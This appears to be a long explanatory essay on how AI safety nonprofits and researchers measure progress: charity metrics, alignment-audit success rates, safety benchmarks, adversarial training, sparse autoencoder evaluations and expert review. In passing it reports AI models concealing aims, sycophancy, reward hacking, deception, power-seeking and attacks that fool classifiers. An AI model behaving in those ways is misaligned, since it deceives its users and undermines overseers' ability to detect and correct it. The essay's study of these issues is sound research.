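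The charity's former head of impact evaluation later explained that no metric had been strong enough to rely on as a company relies on revenue. The closest was a measure built from the in-depth case studies, but it took hundreds of hours to produce and lagged by years. Raters often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier ratings. The charity's own staff did most of the interviews, which may have encouraged polite answers, and outsiders could not check the case studies because they were confidential. The measure also captured only a small part of the charity's impact. The evaluator instead weighed several imperfect sources, including surveys by other organisations, usage data and people's impressions of the quality of the charity's work.

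This approach is sensible, but it makes public reports harder to interpret. The summary of the 80,000 Hours review of 2021 and 2022 begins with podcast listening time, clicks on job vacancies and the number of advice calls, all of which had doubled or tripled since 2020. The former evaluator gave the account above in reply to a reader who asked for changes in people's behaviour to feature more prominently. When an organisation weighs its evidence privately and publishes whatever is easy to count, donors see only the published counts.

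*Feedback from where?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that several organisations use measures detached from results. It faults 80,000 Hours for tracking calls and plan changes but not the long-run impact of the people it advised. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that evaluation had taken about 5 to 10 per cent of the team's time in recent years, and that an outside party had conducted the previous year's interviews to reduce the pressure on interviewees to please. The charity used calls only as an early indicator. It counted calls with applicants above a quality bar, and had checked that this number seemed to track the impact-adjusted changes resulting from its advice.

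A cheap measure is far more useful once somebody has compared it with an expensive one in this way, but the cost is considerable for a small group. For the imaginary interpretability nonprofit, 5 to 10 per cent of the budget would be $75,000 to $150,000 a year, or up to half the cost of employing a researcher.

Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, handles extreme cases differently. According to a reply on its behalf, its main day-to-day metric is the number of active members keeping their pledge. Donations are closer to the goal, but a single billionaire can distort a year's total. The member count is steadier than 80,000 Hours' points, but a member who gives $1,000 counts as much as one who gives $1 million. Other organisations that get most of their value from a few cases face the same trade-off between a steady metric and one that reflects those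 cases.

The essay's author asked for something simpler. If Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, moved $5 million to a charity, it should later ask what the charity did with the money and publish its opinion. The replies described how Founders Pledge assesses and reassesses the charities it recommends, but the author wanted to know what past donations had achieved. A safety group could easily do the same a year after publishing a tool, by asking the teams that downloaded it what they did with it.

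### Six milestones for a funder

The Center for Applied Rationality, whose workshops taught reasoning, offered its funder six milestones instead of a score. It expected to meet 80 per cent of them, or about five, if it got the grant. Without the grant, according to *Metrics and Milestones*, it expected to meet only about 15 per cent, or about one.

The funder could check the first half of the forecast. If each milestone independently had an 80 per cent chance of being met, the centre would meet three or fewer only about one time in ten, so that result would cast doubt on its planning. Once the funder had paid, nobody could check the estimate of what would have happened without the grant.

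All six milestones concerned how the organisation was run, including financial reports, donor relations, staff roles, the handling of workshop participants, and the creation and publication of metrics. Within six months, the centre would start measuring things such as participants' satisfaction, changes in their plans and the staff hours needed for a workshop. Within a year, it would publish the metrics and state explicitly what its mission was, how each metric related to that mission and what the centre intended to achieve. It might also say which metrics it found unsatisfactory.

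These milestones suited the grant's purpose of strengthening the organisation, but the centre could have met all of them without its workshops improving anyone's reasoning. The essay *Feedback from where?* claims that the centre failed to track workshop participants in a standard way over time, but offers no evidence. Even if true, the claim would not show whether the centre published its metrics as promised.

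### What METR and 80,000 Hours report now

METR's progress report for September to November 2025 shows what a larger AI safety research nonprofit tells its donors. Its items can be sorted the same way as those in the latest review by 80,000 Hours, which now also works mainly on AI.

| Class | METR, September–November 2025 | 80,000 Hours, in 2024 unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A senior economist joined | 36.8 staff and contractors, and $10.4 million spent |
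| Output | Evaluations of new AI models, a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, contributions to two standards for evaluations, and the MALT dataset | 45 podcast interviews, 5,498 job vacancies listed, and 1,317 advice calls |
| Outcome | The AI Security Institute used the dataset | 142 people found a job or other opening through the job board; since 2023, 24 placements to which its candidate searches contributed |
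| Impact | No estimate | No estimate |

METR's report consists mostly of outputs and work in progress. For example, METR told donors that its new study of whether AI speeds up software developers had about 40 participants, compared with 16 in the original, and had already tracked more tasks. These figures show that the study is on schedule but do not yet indicate its result. The report covers only one organisation over three months, so it cannot show what AI safety nonprofits in general count, and most outcomes take longer than that to appear.

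Some of METR's outputs are more closely tied to decisions than others. A paper may never influence anyone in particular, but METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release, when the findings could still have affected what OpenAI did. If METR stated under each evaluation which decision it was meant to inform and what the company then decided, donors would learn more than they would from a longer list of models. Companies might not always let METR publish that.

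The review by 80,000 Hours contains more outcomes, mainly because people can report that they found a job. The charity believes the true number of jobs found through its job board could be up to three times as high, since many people report late or never. Its candidate searches are the better example of careful counting. Since 2023 it has drawn up lists of candidates for employers 491 times, but it claims only the 24 placements in which it believes the search made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. There may be other placements it hasn't heard about.

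It was not raising money when it wrote the review and had considered publishing nothing. It also says that the short format made the review more positive, because problems are harder to write about clearly. Donors should expect the same bias in most short progress reports, few of which include this warning.

### When reach misleads

Many of the figures in such reports measure *reach*, the number of people who see or hear an organisation's work, or the time they spend on it. Organisations are tempted to use reach because software counts it automatically and it often grows fast. In 2024 people spent 578,733 hours on material from 80,000 Hours, 30 per cent more than in 2022, while the organisation's costs grew by 56 per cent. The cost per hour therefore rose from about $15 to $18, but this would be a bad sign only if everyone's attention were equally valuable.

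The charity tested that assumption on its own advertising. Over two and a half years it spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and sponsorships of YouTube channels. Newsletter subscriptions doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, and the campaign's results met or exceeded expectations on average. In the second quarter of 2025, staff analysed its impact and found that attracting especially promising users through the adverts cost more than they had hoped. They cut yearly marketing spending from about $3 million to about $1 million.

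The charity moved some of its effort to video. The first long film on its new channel, about the AI 2027 scenario, has had 5.1 million views. People had already spent more than twice as many hours on the charity's material in 2025 as in the whole of 2024, mostly because of video. The charity suspects that its YouTube audience may be less engaged than its other audiences, and it has not yet chosen which metrics to prioritise for the video programme.

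The worst result of the adverts was wasted money, but reach can also work against an organisation's goals, as critics of METR's best-known work have argued. METR's time-horizon graph shows the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In the original version, from March 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. By late 2025, models could complete many of the tasks used to make the graph, and METR was building longer ones.

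In 2026 a critic who had written one of METR's test tasks asked whose decisions the graph had influenced. Safety researchers use it to plan their work, but the critic thought its most widely read uses did little for safety. A *New York Times* article reported that enthusiasts and worriers both cited it, an *Atlantic* article used it as evidence that AI investment was not a bubble, and the venture capital firm Sequoia treated it as a trend for investors to bet on. The critic concluded that the graph probably helped companies and investors more than the public and so may have increased the risk. The critic also compared it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years, which chip makers came to treat as a schedule they had to meet.

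A reply raised several objections. METR published the graph in March 2025, so it cannot have influenced models released earlier. Progress depends on computing power and research, so in that respect the trend is more like a law of physics than like Moore's law. AI 2027 used the graph to estimate when AI would automate coding, and METR has used it to judge whether further development after GPT-5.1 would be dangerous.

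The objection about dates is correct but does not answer a claim about later investment. The comparison with physics is weaker, because computing power costs money and investors provide more money when they expect progress to continue. The critic's evidence also has gaps, because it consists of a few prominent articles the critic selected, and an investor who cites a graph may have planned to invest anyway. The critic conceded that the selection was not comprehensive and that governments may also have learned something useful.

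Counting the graph's readers would not settle the dispute. Suppose an official who acts on the graph reduces the risk ten times as much as an investor who acts on it increases the risk. The graph then reduces the risk overall only if officials make up more than one in eleven of the people who act on it. Doubling the readership without changing the mix would double the effect, good or bad. METR could learn more by asking a few officials and investors what they would have done without the graph, if it questioned them as closely as Cotra questioned the people whom 80,000 Hours had advised.

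The critic also suggested a way to choose what to measure, and preferred METR's research on how easily people can monitor AI systems. If a company tries to improve its score on a good test of monitoring, its systems should become easier to supervise, whereas trying to extend their time horizon makes them more capable whether or not anyone can supervise them. A safety group that expects its measure to become well known should therefore consider what would happen if companies competed to improve their scores on it.

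## Measuring the research itself: benchmarks and test tasks in alignment work

A safety group can count its papers, placements and readers without learning whether its methods work. To find out, it has to measure the technical problem, either with models built for testing or with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Other groups can use the same test, so it can help or mislead a whole field, depending on its quality.

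### A success rate for audits

In an alignment audit, investigators search an AI model for worrying behaviour or aims. Researchers at Anthropic have built AI agents that carry out these audits unaided. They gave the agents test models with planted problems and measured how often the agents succeeded with different tools. Sam Marks, who works on audits at Anthropic, proposed this success rate as a progress metric in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). An auditing researcher's job would be to build tools that raise it.

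Model diffing, for example, compares two versions of a model. Researchers usually check a diffing method by applying it to a few models and judging whether the results look right. Marks would instead give the method to an auditing agent and test whether it helps the agent discover more often that a model trained on insecure code has become misaligned in other ways.

The imaginary interpretability nonprofit's planted-aims score is a simpler version of the same idea. Using agents also allows a group to repeat an audit, because an agent can start afresh, while a human auditor who has learned the answer can't audit the same model again. Detecting a small improvement takes many repetitions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a tool raises the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, a group would need about 390 audits with the tool and 390 without it.

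Marks wants a metric because alignment researchers struggle to say what they are trying to do. People who design model architectures can aim for lower error in predicting text, and people who make models run faster can time them. In alignment, newcomers are unsure what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches deserve more investment, and researchers defer to a few prominent thinkers who disagree with each other. A team may be able to judge whether its project went well only by how people receive the paper.

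### Ngo's case against a number

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, replied under the post that this gets science backwards. He argued that the greatest advances change the concepts people use to describe a problem, so nobody can list beforehand what those advances will solve. Predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would settle was about as hard as inventing the theory. If physicists after Galileo had picked a number to improve, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they could not have known which number mattered.

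Ngo thinks the alignment problem is serious because machine learning researchers improved scores without developing deep explanations of how their systems think. In his view, alignment researchers should supply those explanations, and working towards a score would steer them away from doing so. He also thinks some of the things Marks complains about are healthy. Newcomers to a confusing field ought to be unsure what to work on. Good scientists test their theories against reality and can judge their own research, so they don't need their colleagues to agree on a measure.

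Marks answered that a real insight should let people do something they could not do before. Physicists in 1945 showed that they understood the atom by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Marks added that Ngo's argument counts against setting any concrete problem in advance, whether or not the result is a number.

They agree that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because bad ones mislead people. Marks also thinks that proposing a bad concrete problem is worse than proposing none. He proposed this metric only after working on the techniques behind it, and he was not asking colleagues to invent metrics. They still disagree about whether anybody understands alignment well enough to write a good metric, and whether this is one.

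Ngo is more convincing about how people find new ideas, and Marks about how they check them. Einstein did not arrive at relativity by raising a score, but astronomers later tested it with measurements. An audit score could similarly show whether a new theory of how models represent their aims helps auditors find a model's aims. The score would do harm if funders supported only work that raised it, because a researcher still developing such a theory would have no improvement to report. MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, for example, would have scored nothing for years.

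### Test models and the dangerous case

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found the proposal reasonable but worried that the test models would not resemble the dangerous ones. Current systems don't reliably conceal their aims, so an auditor can often find them just by studying how the systems behave. Greenblatt does not expect that to work on the systems that worry him most. A tool could therefore score well by making easy audits easier, and researchers who spent years raising the score would learn little about hard audits.

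Marks raises the same concern in an appendix to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, warning that if all the evidence comes from planted problems, researchers may develop techniques that work only on those. The appendix suggests adding released models whose faults users have since discovered, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. The imaginary nonprofit, which found only two naturally occurring cases in a quarter, could use such models too, although they would still test only for faults that somebody eventually noticed.

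Good test models are also expensive. Marks estimates that the best one available took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that he could now make another in 1.5 to 3 months. At the imaginary nonprofit's rates, the first would have cost $200,000–300,000 and another would cost about $37,500–75,000, which is still a lot for one test. When he wrote, only one high-quality test model existed for open-ended audits, and his team had used it both to develop its agents and to evaluate them.

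Fabien Roger, another commenter, doubted that small gains in the success rate matter yet. He argued that a given technique tends to succeed on a given test model either almost always or almost never, and that success on one model is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. If so, researchers do best to build a test model on which every existing technique fails, then find a technique that clearly works on it. An average success rate over many test models would not show either achievement.

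### Safety scores that rise with capability

Marks's metric was a proposal, but researchers already use hundreds of safety benchmarks. Scores on many of them improve when developers simply build more capable models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely safety scores correlate with capability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They then scored each model's capability using the weighted combination of these tests that varied most between models, which accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are the same, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

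| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33% |
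| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

The tests of general ability correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average. By that standard, the first four benchmarks measure capability as much as the capability tests do. A developer could raise these scores by training a larger model and report the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

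The low correlations are uncertain because they are based on only 26 models. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −6 to 64 per cent for Discrim-Eval and from 64 to 92 per cent for ETHICS. Several models also came from the same developers, so the true uncertainty is larger.

A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability is a poor measure of what a safety group contributed, because the score would have risen without the group's work. The benchmark may still be relevant to safety, since a more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. The group can partly avoid the problem by comparing the same model before and after applying its method. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It can be sensible for comparing methods of correcting one model's overconfidence, but across language models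 it had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with plain accuracy.

The models in the study, including Llama-3 70B, are now far behind the best, so its exact figures may no longer hold. Its warning about sycophancy remains relevant, since OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025 for flattering users. The same year, Richard Ren and others released MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether a model under pressure will contradict the answers it gives without pressure.

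### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still be a poor measure of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified them by hand. Of these, 81 per cent tested only for risks that researchers had already identified and knew how to trigger, and only two were designed to discover entirely unforeseen behaviour. Just over two-thirds relied on single exchanges, although people use chatbots in long conversations.

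Most of the benchmarks (79 per cent) mainly report the share of tests a model passes, so a trivial failure counts as much as a catastrophic one. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues call the usual result a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because researchers use a set of prompts as a proxy for safety and then a number as a proxy for the model's behaviour on those prompts.

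One paper suggests multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how often real users make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 4.9 per cent of test requests for hateful content and 15.2 per cent of those for sexual content. But hateful requests made up only 0.14 per cent of a sample of real conversations, and sexual ones 5.93 per cent. The formula therefore gives about 7 failures per 100,000 queries for hateful content and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper's table implies 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The method assumes that test prompts are as hard to refuse as real ones, and it can't help with catastrophes that have no past cases to count.

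Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative because classifying benchmarks takes judgement. Their review covers what benchmarks measure, but not whether models with better scores cause less harm. Answering that would require data from real use.

### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022 Redwood Research learned that a project's measures can improve substantially while its goal remains out of reach. It wanted to make an AI system reliable enough to avoid even one catastrophic failure, and it used injuries in fan fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. Each injury it missed counted as a failure.

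The method was adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that fool a model and developers then train the model on them. Contractors wrote stories that fooled the classifier, first unaided and later with a tool that suggested which words to change. Another model paraphrased some of these stories to create more examples.

Very low failure rates are hard to measure directly, so *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used two proxies. The researchers measured how often the classifier failed on stories written to fool it and how long people needed to find a new story that fooled it. They also checked that blocking sentences did not make the stories worse.

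| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fool the classifier, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to fool the classifier, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Readers' preference for filtered stories (50% = no loss of quality) | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Both proxies improved, and the classifier also missed fewer of the stories that had fooled its earlier versions. But the last attacks used in training were of the same kind as those in the main test, so the gain is weaker evidence about other attacks. The time it takes to fool a classifier also depends on who is trying. The contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, while the researchers, using the same tool with different tactics, found much more blatant ones.

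The measured failure rate on ordinary stories did not improve, though the test could hardly have detected an improvement. Two misses in 2,447 injurious examples are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.01 to 0.3 per cent. The team would have needed tens of thousands of injurious examples to show reliably that training had halved the rate, and it had already labelled 100,033 stories to find 2,447.

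Redwood later added a note to its original announcement saying that the tone had been too positive for such weak results. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), the team explained that it had wanted a system that never produced an injury, as far as anybody could tell, but had fallen well short. Adversarial training had neither lowered the failure rate on random samples nor eliminated the most blatant failures. The team did not think this showed that the method can't work, because poor choices in training might explain the result.

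The original paper reported the unchanged failure rate and the researchers' more blatant examples, so the correction was more about emphasis than facts. "Doubled the time needed to break the system" is true and sounds like progress towards reliability, but readers had to compare it with the original aim of no failures to see how far away the goal was. The imaginary nonprofit could make this comparison easier by stating next to every score what result would count as solving the problem.

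The paper predicted that larger models would perform better but leave the situation much the same, and that prediction has held up reasonably well. Small models in 2026 still comply with disguised harmful requests often enough for researchers to use them as a test case. Redwood became better known for AI control, which is research on preventing harm from AI systems even if they are trying to cause it. Marks thinks that field is much closer to having its own metric, because its researchers can test whether systems trying to cause harm fail to do so in standard settings.

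### Which sparse autoencoder is better?

Interpretability researchers have used several successive measures to evaluate one tool, the *sparse autoencoder*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry matches a concept people can recognise.

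Nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers used to compare sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the model's internal activations using a given number of dictionary entries for each. But an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each its own entry, which would explain nothing about the model.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types on eight measures. Autoencoders that scored better on the usual measure did not reliably score better on the others. A type called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was slightly worse at reconstructing the language model's activations but did best on five of the eight measures. It lost its advantage on one of the new measures when the team used a much smaller language model.

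SAEBench became the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. A year later, Chanin, who had helped build it, checked the tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The paper examines whether a score stays the same when someone repeats the test, whether it rises as an autoencoder trains, and whether it matches the right answer in artificial data whose true concepts are known.

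Two measures introduced with SAEBench failed. The first tests whether a biased classifier of professions improves when the entries in an autoencoder's dictionary linked to an irrelevant cue, such as gender, are removed. At its standard setting, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones, and at some other settings better autoencoders tended to score worse. The second tests whether removing the entries for one concept leaves other concepts intact. At its standard setting, it barely correlated with how closely the dictionary matched the true concepts. At some settings, scores on both measures fell as training went on.

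The most reliable measure used 113 datasets, up from five in the original version, but it was still poor at separating similar designs. When Chanin compared four variants of Matryoshka, only seven of 34 scores distinguished them with any confidence, so a researcher who ran most of the tests once would have chosen among the variants largely by chance.

The audit also weakens part of the 2025 result, because the two failed measures were among the five on which Matryoshka had done best. The other three still favour it. The artificial data are a proxy too, and the first measure's match with the truth ranged from excellent to slightly negative as Chanin varied the data. The safer conclusion is therefore that these two measures are unreliable, rather than always misleading.

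### DeepMind's proxy tasks and the ambitious reply

Researchers can test whether a tool helps people do something useful, rather than comparing one proxy with another. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran such a test in early 2025 and reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods on a safety-related detection task. Other researchers had found similar results, and the team lowered the technique's priority.

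In December 2025 the team drew a broader conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues. Over the previous year it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and towards specific problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. It planned to measure progress on *proxy tasks*, each of which has a clear result and stands in for one of those problems. The paper recommends that researchers try the simplest method first, even if it involves no interpretability. They can still explore out of curiosity, but should limit the time and finish by testing what they learned on a proxy task.

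Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim of full understanding a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argued that the aim was still viable because researchers were finding simpler circuits (the parts of a network that perform a particular task) that faithfully explained the network's behaviour. The case for full understanding is that people who know why a system fails can fix the cause, while a method that only improves results on a current task may stop working on later systems.

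This exchange resembles the one between Marks and Ngo, but the two sides are closer because Gao's programme also uses quantitative measures. A researcher can measure how small a circuit is and how well it performs the task with the rest of the network disabled. These are measures of understanding, while DeepMind's are measures of usefulness. A circuit could be small and faithful without helping anyone make a system safer, and a tool could succeed on a proxy task for reasons nobody understands.

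A group of five with two years of funding has more reason to follow DeepMind, because it can learn from a proxy task within weeks that a simple method beats an elegant one. It would then rely on others to pursue the deeper understanding, so it matters to the field that some funders don't ask for proxy tasks.

### When AI agents do the measurable part

Until recently, a good metric mainly helped researchers agree on what worked. Now it also lets them hand the work to AI agents, which can try hundreds of ideas if the results can be scored. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment from earlier in 2026 in which nine agents worked on training a model without correct labels. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the starting point and a model trained on correct labels. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

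Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten problems for which benchmarks exist. Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a small model and saw the score before trying again. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and a method was scored on the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed on each one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero.

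The agents improved the scores on all ten problems. The best methods closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for what the user wants) and 82 per cent for deception, but only 41 per cent for power-seeking and 26 per cent for sycophancy. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained models on a further benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains did not carry over when the agents optimised a single benchmark, which supports using several.

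The agents beat ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, taking 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck, which is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The agents have a clearer advantage on cost, at about $4 an hour against the $150 paid to the researchers.

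The study also shows how a safeguard can miss a loss of capability. The agents' methods had to pass a check that the model had not become less capable. Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that the model's ability to follow instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten passed because the check could detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. If the methods had no effect on this ability and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about one time in a thousand. The first version of the paper had "Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" in its title, and the current version limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

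That limit matters because agents have nothing to optimise where no benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues add that some harder failures may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. They worry that progress on these failures will fall behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

Suppose half of the imaginary nonprofit's work can be scored automatically and half can't, and that agents make the first half ten times faster. A project that took a year would still take 6.6 months, and the half that can't be scored would take up 91 per cent of that time. The researchers should therefore move most of their hours to that half. But they have an incentive to do the opposite, because an hour spent supervising agents now produces far more publishable results. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem with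 a larger reward for the measured task.

People could also use agents on the unscored half and judge the results themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could produce badly misleading assessments of whether an AI system is safe, even if the agents don't try to sabotage the work. Human judges may miss the errors, and results on TASTE, a test of research judgement, suggest that AI models are not yet good replacements for them. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful. It argues that agents can first do a huge amount of experimental work on methods for checking research, and that people could then apply those methods to questions without a benchmark.

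That seems the better use of cheap labour, provided somebody checks that the scores are still informative. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run by the nonprofit Arcadia Impact in which the agents immediately reached the top of the chosen metric, so it could no longer guide their work. If agents raised the imaginary nonprofit's planted-aims score from 78 to 98 per cent over a weekend, the group would be in a similar position and would still need naturally occurring cases.

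## How far expert judgement can replace a metric

After AI agents have maximised a score, someone still has to judge whether the work is any good. Many researchers would rather skip the metric and ask people who know the field from the start.

### What an expert can see

An expert who reads a paper may notice that a modest result removes an obstacle, or that an impressive score comes from a bug. An expert can also approve of a sensible bet that failed, which a metric that records only results can't distinguish from a foolish one. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious safety research, and thanked people whose ambitious projects had not worked out. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that, judging by what people could have known at the start, he was glad the Alignment Research Center had pursued its work.

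In the same reply, Shlegeris wrote that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, had probably been bad for AI safety overall because its researchers could have been doing something else. Leo Gao, who defends the ambitious version of that research, would presumably disagree. The imaginary interpretability nonprofit could therefore get a very good or a very bad rating depending on which of them its funder asked.

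### Agreement beyond chance

*Inter-rater reliability* is the degree to which different judges give the same work the same rating. The simplest measure, the percentage of cases on which they agree, is misleading. Suppose two judges each choose 5 of 20 proposals to fund, and only 2 proposals are on both lists. The judges disagree about 6 proposals and agree about 14, or 70 per cent. But judges who picked at random would agree about 62.5 per cent on average, because both reject most proposals. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement is above chance, as a fraction of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Here it is only (70 − 62.5) ÷ (100 − 62.5) = 0.2.

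NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has tested its own reviewers twice. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two independent committees. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they split on the other 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees split on 23 per cent, and a second review would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. In both years kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about a third.

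In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported even less agreement. They recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications for cancer research. Two ratings of the same application were no more alike than two ratings of different applications. The reviewers also disagreed about how much a given number of weaknesses should lower a score.

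However, these applications were all fairly good. The NIH had funded 16 of them at the first attempt and the other nine after revision. Small differences in quality are hard to agree on, and the judges would probably have agreed more if some of the applications had been hopeless.

### Do the scores predict anything?

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so it matters more whether the work they like turns out well. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with the papers' citations seven years later. Scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but better scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

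Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, give a more favourable picture of peer review at the NIH. Across more than 130,000 funded grants, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents, after adjusting for the applicants' records and institutions. A sample this large can reveal even a weak relationship, so the result is consistent with reviewers disagreeing a lot about any single application.

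Experts are therefore more useful to a director for rejecting weak projects than for ranking strong ones. Unfortunately, ranking the strong ones matters more if a few results account for most of the value of safety research.

### Relative values from six researchers

For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere, then at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, had six researchers from the effective altruism community compare 15 very different research documents. Each researcher spent an hour or two using an app that showed two documents at a time, and estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other.

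The answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. The researchers also contradicted themselves. In a made-up example, someone might rate A at ten times the value of B and B at ten times the value of C, but then rate A at five times the value of C, not a hundred. A simple ranking would have hidden this, because the order is the same each time.

When answers are this far apart, the result depends on how one averages them. Suppose five researchers consider documents A and B equally valuable, and a sixth considers A 1,000 times as valuable as B. The ordinary mean of the six ratios is 167.5, the geometric mean is 3.2 and the median is 1. None of these is obviously right, since the sixth researcher may be the only one who has seen why A matters.

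Sempere ran a similar exercise on nine large AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018, again with six researchers. He suggested using the method to produce a rough evaluation where none exists, or to find out where people disagree. For important decisions he recommended slower work, such as explicitly modelling how each grant was supposed to have an effect.

### Ten researchers and 135 safety proposals

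The most detailed evidence from AI safety comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark for testing AI models. Building it first required finding out how well human experts agree. Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model wrote 135 short research proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

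The table shows how often two researchers from different pairs, who had not talked to each other, preferred the same proposal when given two. Random choices would match 50 per cent of the time.

| The researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Taken together, the researchers barely beat chance, and discussion didn't help. Only the confident judgements made after discussion were clearly better, and they made up fewer than one in five comparisons. More than half of these confident judgements came from one researcher, whose agreement with others rose only from 59 to 62 per cent.

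The comparison with people who were not in the conversation is a strength of the design. In an earlier study with four mock NIH panels, Pier and colleagues found that discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. A funder who watches a panel reach consensus could easily mistake the consensus for accuracy.

The researchers may know something even though their agreement was close to chance. If each comparison has a right answer and the judges err independently and equally often, 53 per cent agreement means that each is right about 62 per cent of the time. The proposals also came from the same model and had passed several rounds of filtering, so, like the NIH applications, they may have been hard to tell apart.

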